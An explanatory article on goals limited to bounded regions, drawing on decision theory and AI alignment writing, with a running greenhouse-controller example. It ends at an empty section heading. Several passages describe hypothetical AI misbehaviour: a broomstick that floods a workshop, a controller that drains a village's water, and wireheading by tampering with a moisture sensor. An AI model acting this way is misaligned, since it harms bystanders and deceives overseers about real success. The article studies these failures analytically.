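# Goals defined over bounded regions instead of whole world histories

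## What it means to limit a goal to a region

A local goal is a goal whose success depends only on what happens inside a finite part of the world, usually over a limited time. Keeping a greenhouse warm overnight is a local goal, while ending deaths from cancer everywhere is not. The subject belongs to decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally under uncertainty, and to AI research on what goals to give artificial agents. Decision theory usually attaches value to complete histories of the world, which no person or machine can write down, predict or check. Replacing the history with a finite region raises the technical problem of how to treat everything outside the region, and the practical problem of whether a system with such a goal then behaves as its designers hoped.

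### Utility over whole histories

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, breaks a decision into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do, a state is something outside the agent's control that affects the result, and an outcome is what the two produce together. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can compare outcomes and average them by probability. The expected utility of an act A is

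EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rational act is the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for a walker who may take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Change the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, and the advice flips: 4 for taking it, 4.4 for leaving it. The numbers have to carry strength of preference as well as rank.

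Three outcomes are enough here because the walker ignores nearly everything else. "Wet" covers both a walk that ends in a hot bath and one that ends in pneumonia. If that difference matters, the outcome has to be split, and there is no natural place to stop splitting short of a world history, which is a complete description of everything that happens, everywhere, from beginning to end. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) describes a view of this kind, which he calls "reductive utility". In this view, a world is one possible physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's preferences are a computable function from worlds to real numbers. Demski describes the view in order to argue against it. He could not recall anyone defending it in full, though he thought many of its assumptions were common.

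A utility function over whole world histories can capture anything anyone could care about, because a history includes everything that happens. For the same reason, knowing only that an agent maximises such a function reveals little about how it will behave. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) shows this by constructing a utility function for any pattern of behaviour. The function awards 1 point at every step where the agent does what the pattern prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the pattern then maximises utility perfectly, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Shah notes that utility maximisation constrains behaviour more when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but snapshots cannot express everything people value.

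### Causal graphs, regions and boundaries

Separating a region from the rest of the world requires some account of how the parts affect one another. One way to give that account is a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) builds one for a gas grill. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put the meat on. The connection, knob, igniter and placing of the meat are exogenous variables, meaning that their values come from outside the model. These values determine all the others. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, then the flame is high and the meat is well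 done. The graph leaves out oxygen, although the model's equations hold only where there is enough of it.

The grill is a small example of a region, a finite part of the world in space and time or in a set of variables. A region's boundary condition is what one knows or assumes about outside influences on it. For the grill, this includes the four exogenous settings in the model and the presence of oxygen, which the modeller assumed but did not list.

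In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Judea Pearl argues that talk of causes depends on a boundary like this. A model of the entire universe leaves nobody outside it to intervene, so it has no distinction between manipulator and manipulated, and therefore no causation. In practice, scientists study one piece of the universe and summarise the rest as boundary conditions. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and a ray of light. The hand's movement changes the angle of the ray if the piece under study is the object in view, but the ray causes the hand to move if the piece is the brain.

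Suppose a controller must keep the crop in one greenhouse alive for one day. It operates a valve that lets in water from a reservoir that a village also uses. The natural region is the inside of the greenhouse for that day, with variables for temperature, soil moisture and the condition of the crop. Arrows enter the region from the sun and the reservoir. A boundary condition might be that sunlight follows the forecast and the pipe can deliver 1,000 litres. One arrow also leaves the region, because drawing water leaves less for the village. A boundary condition covers only what enters, so it doesn't include the village's loss.

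How much of the outside matters depends on how long the goal runs. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact for worlds that change step by step under local rules. It defines the "boundary-space" of a finite region for k steps as the outside locations whose present contents, together with the region's own, determine what the region will contain k steps later. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and its eight neighbours. Predicting one cell a single step ahead therefore requires knowing 8 other cells. Two steps require 24, because the neighbours have neighbours, and k steps require (2k + 1)² − 1, or 440 for ten steps. The present state of the region and its boundary determines the region's next state but not the boundary's. Anyone modelling the greenhouse has the same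 problem, and can either survey a wide area at dawn, including clouds and village taps, or make assumptions about what will cross the boundary each hour.

### What people hope to make local, and why

The goal is the obvious thing to limit to a region, but counterfactuals could be limited too. These are statements about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the crop would have died had the valve stayed shut. An agent needs them to compare its options. People also hope to limit the target of oversight, which is whatever a human or a monitoring system has to check to judge an AI system's work.

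Limited computation is one reason to limit a goal to a region. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy has no room for even one hypothesis that is true in every detail. Lewandowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion formally. They model the agent as a finite automaton running inside an unbounded world, where a bigger agent can do more but every agent remains smaller than the world that contains it.

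The second reason is that people cannot judge whole histories, and more computing power would not change that. An overseer can, however, judge a single step. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training AI systems on rewards, makes use of this. It optimises each action only over a short horizon, with a reward that combines the immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Training gives the system no incentive to learn an opaque plan that pays off many steps later, because such a plan earns no extra reward or approval. The distant future affects training only through the overseer's estimate, whose quality depends on the overseer's foresight.

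People also hope that a narrow goal is safer, but whether it is depends on what the system does to pursue it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the hoped-for kind of goal, a task, as one that a system can fulfil as well as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible meets none of these conditions.

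### Local goals, local models and local behaviour

Calling an agent "local" can conflate three properties. A local goal depends only on what happens in the region, a local model covers only the region, and local behaviour affects only the region. None of these guarantees another, as variations on the greenhouse example show.

Suppose the controller's goal concerns only the crop, with a utility of 1 if the crop is alive at the end of the day and 0 if it is dead, but its detailed model covers the whole valley. If 300 litres of water give the crop a 95% chance of survival and 900 litres give it 97%, the expected utilities are 0.95 and 0.97, so the controller draws 900 litres. If the model predicts that the villagers will open their taps at noon and leave too little, the controller draws the water before noon.

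The controller could instead be scored on the whole valley's harvest for the year, but use only equations for its own greenhouse, in which the pipe never runs low. It would then have a local model without a local goal. Its behaviour would still affect things outside the greenhouse, this time because its calculations leave out the village.

A system's behaviour can be local even when its model and goal are not. Suppose a greenhouse is sealed and has its own water tank. Its controller may have a model of the whole valley and a goal that covers the whole valley, but its valve will move only water that is already inside the greenhouse.

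Arbital gives an example of a local goal that doesn't produce local behaviour. A magic broomstick gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and no outcome scores higher. Nobody else needs the water. Although the space is small, the deadline is close and the job seems easy to finish, the broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory may be faulty. Each extra bucket very slightly raises the probability that it is full, and so the expected utility, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore lists separate remedies: restricting what a system models (other minds in particular), limiting how much it tries to do, and penalising large effects.

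### Shimi's measure of locality

In *Locality of goals*, Adam Shimi (2020) tried to define how local a goal is. His definition starts with a model of the world that contains the system, perhaps a causal graph, and uses the smallest ball centred on the system that contains enough information to evaluate the goal. Locality is inversely proportional to the ball's radius. The radius is almost zero for the goal "my sensor reads 23" and a few metres for "keep the room at 23 °C". For "no death from cancer in the whole world", the ball must cover the planet.

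The sensor example draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. Dennett observed that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat, and that the same mechanism attached to other devices would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Shimi concludes that the thermostat's goal concerns only the state of its sensor. As the device gains a camera, a position signal and some general reasoning, it could work in fewer and fewer places, until it becomes reasonable to say that its goal is about the particular room it is in.

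Shimi also draws on a division that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in conversation. It sorts goals by what they depend on:

| The goal depends on | Shimi's example | A greenhouse version |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | most human goals | the crop is alive |
| the input | the simple thermostat | the moisture sensor reads above 30% |
| the output | a robot that just twitches | the valve opens every hour |
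| the internals | a very depressed person whose only aim is to feel good | the controller's log lists the crop as alive |

Many goals mix these. The distinction matters because a jammed sensor fully satisfies the input version while the crop dies. This kind of tampering, in which a system secures the signal of success without the success, is called wireheading. A summary of Shimi's post for the Alignment Newsletter links extremely local goals to the danger of wireheading and extremely non-local goals to the danger of resource gathering. On this account, reducing a goal's radius does not necessarily make it safer.

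If the model includes time, the ball extends into the past and the future, and the measure then captures how short-sighted a goal is. Shimi distinguishes short-sighted goals from short-term ones. Someone might want, at every hour forever, to have an ice cream within the four hours before or after. Each instance needs only an eight-hour window, but the goal never ends. This example shows a gap in the definition, because checking that the goal held at *every* hour would take the whole future. For the goal to count as short-sighted, the radius has to apply to each instance separately.

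### Objections to the measure

In the most detailed comment on the post, the commenter first asked who checks whether a goal has been met. Suppose an observer can confirm a system's success by reading a memory cell 30 centimetres away, while the system must consult another one 200 miles off. The commenter thought the longer distance was the relevant one, because it shows how far the system's influence has to reach. But the system has only its inputs, internal state and outputs to go on, so from its side the distance may disappear, and perhaps no goal is really about the environment. That last step seems too quick, because a crop can be dead while every sensor reports it healthy, and a goal about the crop has then failed whether or not the controller can tell. The original definition leaves unclear whether the ball must contain what the goal depends on or the system's evidence about it.

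The same commenter pointed out that the radius depends on how the world turns out. The goal "keep this room above 23 degrees" covers a small region if the room stays where it is, but a much larger one if somebody moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four and sends each piece to a different galaxy. In the worst case the radius has no limit, so almost every goal about the environment scores zero and almost every other goal scores about one, which makes the number useless.

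A deadline weakens this objection by limiting how far the greenhouse could move. In one day it could travel no further than light does, about 26 billion kilometres, and a lorry at 80 kilometres an hour could carry it 1,920 kilometres. Both radii are still absurdly large for a greenhouse. The commenter's suggestion for handling uncertainty in general works better, which is to measure how far one must look to know *with a given probability* that the goal has succeeded. Greenhouses rarely move, so 99.9% confidence might need only a few metres. Another option is to define the goal over fixed coordinates instead of over an object. This keeps the radius fixed, but if someone takes the greenhouse away, the controller's goal will be about a bare patch of ground.

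A separate problem is that a goal about one distant object gets the same score as a goal about everything within that distance. For example, a goal about a vase 1,000 kilometres away and a goal about everything within 1,000 kilometres both need a ball with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around the system. Shimi had offered an alternative that lets the ball be centred anywhere and adds its distance from the system to its radius, but the vase would still score 1,000 kilometres plus a metre. The commenter proposed covering the necessary information with several balls, none smaller than some minimum, and adding up their radii. With a minimum radius of one metre, the vase scores one metre and the full surroundings score a million. A goal about two greenhouses at opposite ends of a country also no longer scores like a goal about the whole country.

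Shimi raised a related idea from distributed computing, the study of networks of communicating machines. Researchers in that field measure how far into the network a machine must look to compute its answer. More recently, they have also measured "volume", the size of the connected part of the network it must examine, which may look nothing like a ball. Shimi was replying to another reader, who had linked locality to Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen one part of a system off from the rest.

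The commenter doubted that locality should be a single number, since what matters is usually some region, perhaps in several pieces. The greenhouse example supports this. A ball 20 metres across and one day long is enough to see whether the crop lives, so the goal is very local by any of these measures. The reservoir, two kilometres up the road, affects none of the scores, because they measure where one has to look to evaluate the goal. The village's trouble comes from what the controller uses to achieve it.

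## Choosing what carries the value: histories, small models or events

Whoever specifies a goal has to decide whether to assign utilities to complete histories of the world, to the outcomes of a simplified model, or to single propositions such as "the crop survives". Scoring histories requires a rule that works on any possible universe. Scoring the outcomes of a simplified model requires less, but someone has to work out beforehand what each outcome is worth, averaging over everything the model leaves out. Propositions need only cover what the agent can think about, but their scores change whenever the agent's beliefs do.

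### Complete histories

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* breaks reductive utility into three tenets. The first two are that worlds are physical configurations, such as arrangements of particles, and that utility depends only on the world. If people care about beauty or consciousness, the utility function must therefore contain a way to detect them among the particles. For example, a greenhouse controller would need a test that recognises a living tomato plant in an arrangement of quarks, and a new test if physicists replaced quarks with something else in their theories.

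The third tenet is that utility is computable. Suppose an infinite string of ones and zeros describes the world. A utility function is computable if some program can take that string and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and halt. A program that halts has read only finitely many digits. Two worlds that agree on those digits get the same printed number, so their true utilities can differ by at most twice the margin. Details far enough along the string can therefore make only a tiny difference to the utility, a property mathematicians call continuity.

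Some simple goals break this rule. Demski's example is a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. Write the history as a string with a 1 on the day of the press and zeros elsewhere. A program can look for the 1 and print 10 when it finds it, but on the string of all zeros it searches forever. Programming it to give up and print −10 after 1,000 zeros doesn't help, because it would then also print −10 for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, an error of 20.

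The example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which putting off pressing the button for one more day always seems harmless, but putting it off forever is the worst result. A defender of reductive utility can see it as an advantage that the view rules out such goals. Demski thinks the preference may be legitimate, and he takes this as a reason to give up the view.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the press counts only in the first 30 days, the program reads 30 digits and stops. The same holds for any goal about a region with a finite description, so a bounded goal is computable even if its designer defines it over whole histories. The designer still needs the quark-level plant detector, however, and a deadline doesn't make it easier to write.

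### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage allowed a "world" to be any object that a person is concerned about. If only the brown egg in a dozen matters, the world can be that egg, with two states, good and rotten. The whole dozen has 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "the brown egg is rotten" is true in 2,048 of them. So a state of a small world is a set of states of a larger one. Savage considered using the entire history of the universe as the world for every problem, but his main objection was that the idea was too vague.

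Savage also thought that nobody could use it. Taken to its limit, the proverb "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one detailed policy for the rest of life, taking into account every possible state of the universe. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Instead, they confine their attention to a world small enough to plan in.

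An outcome that looks certain in a small world is a gamble in the "grand world", which contains everything the person choosing cares about. The right utility for the outcome is the expected utility of that gamble. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The convertible is a good choice only if Jones gets the long holiday in the sun that he hopes for, and the value of the cash depends on inflation and on whether anyone in the family falls ill.

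Suppose the greenhouse controller can water the crop in two ways. Act A opens the valve fully and saves the crop for certain, while act B opens it partway and saves the crop with probability 0.9. A living crop is worth 10 and a dead one 0. A fuller model includes the village, whose water runs out with probability 0.5 under act A and never under act B. In this model, a living crop and a dry village are together worth −20.

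| | Act A | Act B | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | A |
| Fuller model | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 | 9 | B |

The probabilities in the small model are correct, but it mistakenly uses one label, "crop alive", for two prospects, worth −5 on average after act A and 10 after act B. Merging them is safe only if a coarse outcome has the same expected utility in the grand world whichever act produces it. If p is the probability that act A drains the village, A is worth 10 − 30p, which is less than B is worth once p exceeds 1/30, or about 3.3%. A designer could repair the small model without adding the village to it, by scoring "crop alive after A" at −5, but would know to do this only after thinking about the village.

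Savage worked out a further condition, which concerns the states instead of the acts. Take any two outcomes f and g of the small world and any event B that the small world can describe and that has some chance of happening. The condition is

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

where E is expected utility in the grand world. In words, the gap in value between two outcomes must not depend on which event occurs. Savage called a small world that passes a microcosm. A pseudo-microcosm obeys all his axioms of rational preference, but the probabilities that one would infer from the person's choices in it may differ from the person's real probabilities. It is a true microcosm only if the two agree.

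The probability inferred from a grower's choices can differ from the grower's actual forecast. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.5. A frost kills most of the crops in the valley, so a living crop is then worth 15 more than a dead one, compared with 5 more on a mild night. The average difference is 10. Savage's formula weights each event by what is at stake in it, which gives frost an apparent probability of 0.5 × 15 / 10 = 0.75. The grower's choices are sensible, but they look like those of someone who expects frost three nights in four. A designer would go wrong by combining the actual forecast of 0.5 with a flat value of 10 for a living crop. A heater that saves the crop only in frost and a fan that saves it only on mild nights would then both score 5, although their true gains are 7.5 and 2.5.

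Savage was dissatisfied with his condition because he saw no way to verify it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He found some consolation in the fact that, if the small world obeys his axioms, the condition holds as long as two outcomes have different but fixed grand-world values. But he had also said that outcomes with fixed values are an idealisation that may never be well approximated.

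### Whether a small world is an approximation at all

Averaging the outside into a coarse outcome works because expected utility is itself an average. It fails for some other theories of choice. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows this for Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has an expected utility of 1, which stays the same if the two lower outcomes are merged into one worth their average of 0.5. In a version of Buchak's theory that squares the probabilities, the gamble is worth 5/9, but its value drops to 4/9 if the two lower outcomes are merged into one worth their risk-weighted average of 1/4. Simplifying the outcomes for an agent that is cautious in this way can therefore change its decisions.

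Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg discuss a way around this restriction, which they trace to the decision theorist Edward McClennen. On this view, the outcomes at whatever horizon an agent sets are final for that agent. Thoma and Weisberg doubt this because value seems to lie in the detailed outcomes, with the small problem serving only as a model of the large one.

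Much of the dispute over bounded goals is about whether the bounded goal is complete in itself or stands in for a larger one. If the controller's goal really ends at the greenhouse wall, "crop alive" is worth 10 by stipulation, and leaving the village out of the small model is not a mistake. But the designers care about the village, so for them the controller's goal stands in for a larger one, and Savage's conditions apply to it in full.

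### Where a small world comes from

Savage offered no rules for choosing a small world and suspected that none existed. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later economists forgot the theory was restricted to small worlds and came to treat it as the rational way to decide anything. In Binmore's reading, the axioms require only consistency, which a person reaches through a laborious process he calls massaging. She imagines every piece of evidence that might come in, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Only then does she have probabilities that the theory can use. This is possible for a game, which is a small world almost by definition, but not for science or finance, where nobody can list the possible surprises beforehand.

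After a surprise, the old probabilities may be of very little use for judging the newly noticed possibilities. Binmore would give each of these possibilities a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white lies anywhere between 0 and 2/3. A controller that has just learned that the village exists is in a similar position, with no grounds yet for the figure of one half used above.

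Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, divides decision-making into two stages, first choosing a small world and then solving it. Decision theory covers the second stage, but there is no adequate theory of the first. Greco points out that if we add a catch-all state to cover omissions, "something I haven't thought of", with a probability of perhaps 1%, nobody knows what payoff to give each act in that state. The listed states don't fully determine the payoffs either, since a poker player who calls a bet with the better hand may still lose if the opponent is angry enough to shoot. Greco prefers an agent that stays ready to replace its small world. A machine would need something to trigger that replacement, and the trigger is just as hard to specify.

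In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) claims less for small worlds. Shafer argues that people construct them, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy which compares the problem with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or poor, and sometimes a different argument is better.

More can be said about when a small world, once chosen, gives the right answer. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, compare a decision-maker who is aware of only some facts and choices with a fully aware version of the same person. They look for conditions under which the first would choose as the second does. One condition concerns the form of the utility function:

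u = u_c + u_n + k × u_c × u_n

Here u_c is the value of the part of the world she considers, u_n is the value of the part she doesn't, and k is a constant. The formula equals u_n + u_c × (1 + k × u_n), and Grant and Quiggin require the bracket to be positive. The neglected part can then change how much better one option is than another, but not which one is better. With k = 0.1 and u_n = 5, for example, options worth 10 and 9 in the small world are worth 20 and 18.5 in the large one.

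The other condition is that the neglected facts are statistically independent of the considered ones. The frosty valley example violates this condition because the fate of other growers' crops depends on the frost and also multiplies the value of this crop. If k is zero, independence is unnecessary because value adds up across the two parts, but whether value adds up that way is a separate question.

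In the greenhouse case with the village, no choice of k helps. The formula requires u_n to depend only on facts and choices that the decision-maker has left out, but she has considered opening the valve, and doing so changes the village's supply. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". Making the decision-maker aware of more can improve her choices only if the conditions fail; otherwise it just gives her more to calculate. She can't tell whether they hold. She also can't know for certain that she has overlooked something, although experience may give her good reason to suspect it and to use rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

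### Events

The third option doesn't require the agent to have a complete set of states, large or small. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed it in the 1960s. It assigns a probability and a desirability to events, which are propositions the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". An event's desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the event is true. A world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it. No such event has to exist, and in Bolker's version none does, because every event can be divided into more specific ones.

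One rule ties the desirabilities together. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the crop has a 0.6 probability of surviving the day in good condition, an outcome worth 10, and a 0.2 probability of surviving but being stunted, an outcome worth 2. "The crop survives" is then worth (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8. "Good condition" can be divided further into cases where the market price is high, worth 12, and cases where it is low, worth 8, each with probability 0.3. These average to 10, so "the crop survives" is still worth 8. The agent can stop dividing at any level of detail, provided the value of each event is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts.

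The figure of 8 depends partly on beliefs about probabilities. If the two probabilities are swapped, "the crop survives" is worth (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 4, although nobody's tastes have changed. A designer therefore can't permanently set "crop survives = 8" in a machine. The machine has to revise the value as it learns, and the designer has to trust how it does so.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, prefer events to Savage's setup for two reasons. First, Savage treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, and his agent must rank every such function, including absurd ones such as "nuclear war if it rains, alien attack if it doesn't". An agent that uses events can leave out whatever it considers impossible. Second, an agent that uses events can assign probabilities to its own acts, such as "I will open the valve", which Savage's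 agent can't do. One commenter replied that Savage's theory can also allow this if one stretches the definitions of state, act and outcome, and suspected that the event framework requires a more elaborate set of preferences to begin with.

Events also differ less from states than they seem to. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, note that, by a theorem of Marshall Stone, any such system of propositions has the same structure as a system of sets. One can therefore almost always reinterpret events as sets of states. The framework changes how much the agent has to represent, since the states can exist in the mathematics without the agent listing them.

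Samet and Schmeidler also give a test for when to stop adding detail. An outcome is final if no further detail would change how welcome it is. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors accept it, reject it or ask for revisions. She may still hope that Alice handles it rather than Bob, because acceptance is more likely with Alice. But "Alice handles the paper" is not a final outcome, because adding "and it needs revision" changes how welcome the news is. "The editors accept the paper" is final, because adding that Alice handled it changes nothing. By this test, "the crop survives" is not a final outcome for the greenhouse's designers, because adding "and the village is dry" makes it much worse. The test reveals the fault in the small model only if somebody thinks of adding the village.

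### Demski's case and Kosoy's reply

Demski argues for events because an agent that uses them never has to score a whole world. It needs only expectations about events and a coherent way to update them, so the endless button causes no trouble. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility drops to about −3.3. After two days, they are 0.8 and −6. Each update is simple arithmetic, even though no program can compute the utility function over histories. The agent presses immediately, because doing so is worth 10.

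Demski does not offer this as a solution to the paradox. If waiting brings a real benefit, an agent may keep believing that it will eventually press the button and never do so, even though its beliefs are coherent. He counts this as a possible alignment problem, since the agent's designers might well object.

In a review posted beneath *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, agreed that ontology, the choice of the basic things that preferences are about, is a real problem. An agent whose utility function refers to particles is in trouble when its theory of physics changes. But she thought events were at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to state the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove something useful about the result. She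 also thought events were unnecessary, because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the ontology problem and keeps a utility function. It does, however, use a different kind of expectation from the ordinary one and restrict which utility functions are allowed.

Kosoy doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and she showed that the easy arithmetic above depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose coin flips select a random computer program at the beginning of time, and someone presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. That number is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. An agent with these beliefs therefore can't compute its expected utility, whether it assigns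 utility to events or to worlds.

Demski later conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy". He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can attach directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The last point hardly matters for bounded goals, because a deadline already makes the goal computable. The first two matter more because they let a designer say "the crop survives" without defining it in terms of particles, as reductive utility would require. Kosoy's objection still applies, since the proposition has to mean the same thing to the machine as it does to the designer, and nothing in the event framework ensures this.

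### Reading a goal's location from behaviour

Suppose the designers have chosen an event inside the greenhouse and trained a controller to pursue it. An argument by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, implies that watching the controller is not enough to confirm that its goal concerns the crop and not, say, the sensor.

Divide the variables in the agent's model into observations O, actions A and hidden variables L, such as the true state of the crop. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of a utility u that may depend on all three. Now define a new utility by averaging out the hidden variables:

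u′(O, A) = E[u(O, A, L) | O, A]

The new function u′ depends only on what the agent sees and does. Averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging in one, so every plan has the same expected value under u′ as under u. An agent with u′ therefore behaves the same as one with u in every situation the model covers.

Suppose u is 1 if the crop is alive at dusk and 0 otherwise. If the controller has watered the soil and the sensor reads "moist", the crop is alive with probability 0.95, so u′ assigns 0.95 to that record of readings and actions. If the controller has instead splashed water on the sensor to get the same reading, the probability is only 0.3, and u′ assigns that value. An agent that values only its own record therefore has no more reason to tamper with the sensor than an agent that values the crop. In Shimi's terms, its goal has a radius of almost zero, yet it acts exactly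 like an agent whose goal extends to the plants. The same construction works for a goal about the whole planet, so an agent whose goal has a tiny radius may still gather resources, and resource gathering isn't evidence that an agent's goal has a large radius.

The two agents still differ, because u′ has the original agent's beliefs built into its numbers. Suppose engineers move both controllers to a greenhouse with a more delicate crop, where watering followed by a "moist" reading means only a 60% chance of survival, and correct both models to match. The controller that values the crop now scores that record at 0.6 and may look for a better method. The other still scores it at 0.95 and carries on as before. To find out where a goal is located, the engineers would have to change what the system believes while leaving its goal alone, or look inside the system.

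## Testing whether value divides at the boundary

A controller that scores only its own greenhouse gives a living crop the same score whatever happens elsewhere. That is right if total value is the sum of a term for the inside and a term for the outside:

u(inside, outside) = f(inside) + g(outside)

Value of this form is separable because no term depends jointly on the two parts. When two options differ only in what they do to the inside, g is the same for both, so f alone gives their correct ranking and difference in value. Comparing options that also change the outside requires g as well. In the village example, even if value divided at the greenhouse wall, a controller that maximised f alone would still drain the reservoir.

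### The four-case test

Let 1 mean that things go well and 0 that they go badly, first for the inside and then for the outside. Value divides at the boundary if and only if

u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0) = 0

Equivalently, success inside adds the same amount of value whether the outside goes well or badly. If either side has more than two possible states, the sum must be zero for every pair of inside states combined with every pair of outside states.

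Suppose the greenhouse holds one of the last two stocks of a rare plant, and the other stock is in a distant country.

| | Other stock survives | Other stock dies |
|---|---|---|
| This stock survives | 10 | 9 |
| This stock dies | 9 | 0 |

The test gives 10 − 9 − 9 + 0 = −8, so the value does not divide. Saving this stock adds 1 if the other survives and 9 if the other dies. If the other survives with probability q, saving this one adds 9 − 8q on average. A rescue that sacrifices 3 on the same scale is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 0.75, and nothing inside the greenhouse reveals q.

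A negative result means the two parts can partly replace each other, and a positive one means they are worth more together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove 2013, first published in 1995) gives an example of the positive kind. Being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy but poor 2, wealthy but ill 1, and neither 0, so the test gives 2. Bacchus and Grove call two parts additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each part, taken by itself, the same probabilities. Health and wealth are not additively independent here. A gamble in which all four combinations are equally likely is worth 2, while a coin toss between having both and having neither is worth 2.5, although each gamble gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

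For the plants, the correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose the two greenhouses share an electricity grid that holds through a cold night with probability 0.9, and the other stock lives only if the grid holds. With a mains heater, both stocks live or die together, for an expected value of 9. A diesel heater works with probability 0.88, independently of the grid, so both stocks live with probability 0.792 and exactly one lives with probability 0.196. The expected value is then 0.792 × 10 + 0.196 × 9 = 9.68. A controller that scores only its own stock chooses the mains heater, because 0.9 is higher than 0.88.

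Survival is better than death in every column of the table, so "keep this stock alive" at least ranks the two correctly. Bacchus and Grove call this weaker property utility independence. Grant and Quiggin's formula from the discussion of small worlds also has it, and fits the table with k = −8/81. Some preferences lack even this property. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions choosing a wine and a main course in a restaurant, where the better wine may depend on the dish.

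### From independent rankings to sums

Under some technical assumptions, value can be written as a sum over places if and only if the ranking of what happens in any set of places does not depend on what happens in the others. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, explains this theorem of Gérard Debreu's, which holds even though the condition on rankings sounds less demanding than a sum. In Carlsmith's example of three planets, if replacing mud with puppies on planet 1 ever improves the whole, then it always does, whatever is on planets 2 and 3. If the same holds for every subset of planets, the value of the whole can be written as a sum with one term per planet.

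The proof takes some improvement on planet 1 as the unit. An improvement on another planet also counts as one unit if it would exactly compensate for losing that one. Because the rankings are independent, these exchange rates never change, so units can be moved between planets without changing the overall value. For example, (1, 5, 9) is as good as (9, 4, 2), which is better than (3, 4, 2) because only the first planet differs and 9 is more than 3. By the same reasoning, the option with the larger total is always better. The proof requires that an exact compensation always exist, which fails if the only options are mud, flowers and puppies.

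This theorem concerns the ranking of guaranteed outcomes, but choices under risk also depend on the gaps in value between outcomes, as the umbrella example showed. For the rare plants, the values 2, 1, 1 and 0 also fit the ranking "both, then either, then neither", and they pass the four-case test. But with those values, a 51% chance of saving both stocks and a 49% chance of saving neither would be better than saving one for certain. With 10, 9, 9 and 0, the chance of saving both would have to exceed 90%.

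### Moving a fact to the boundary

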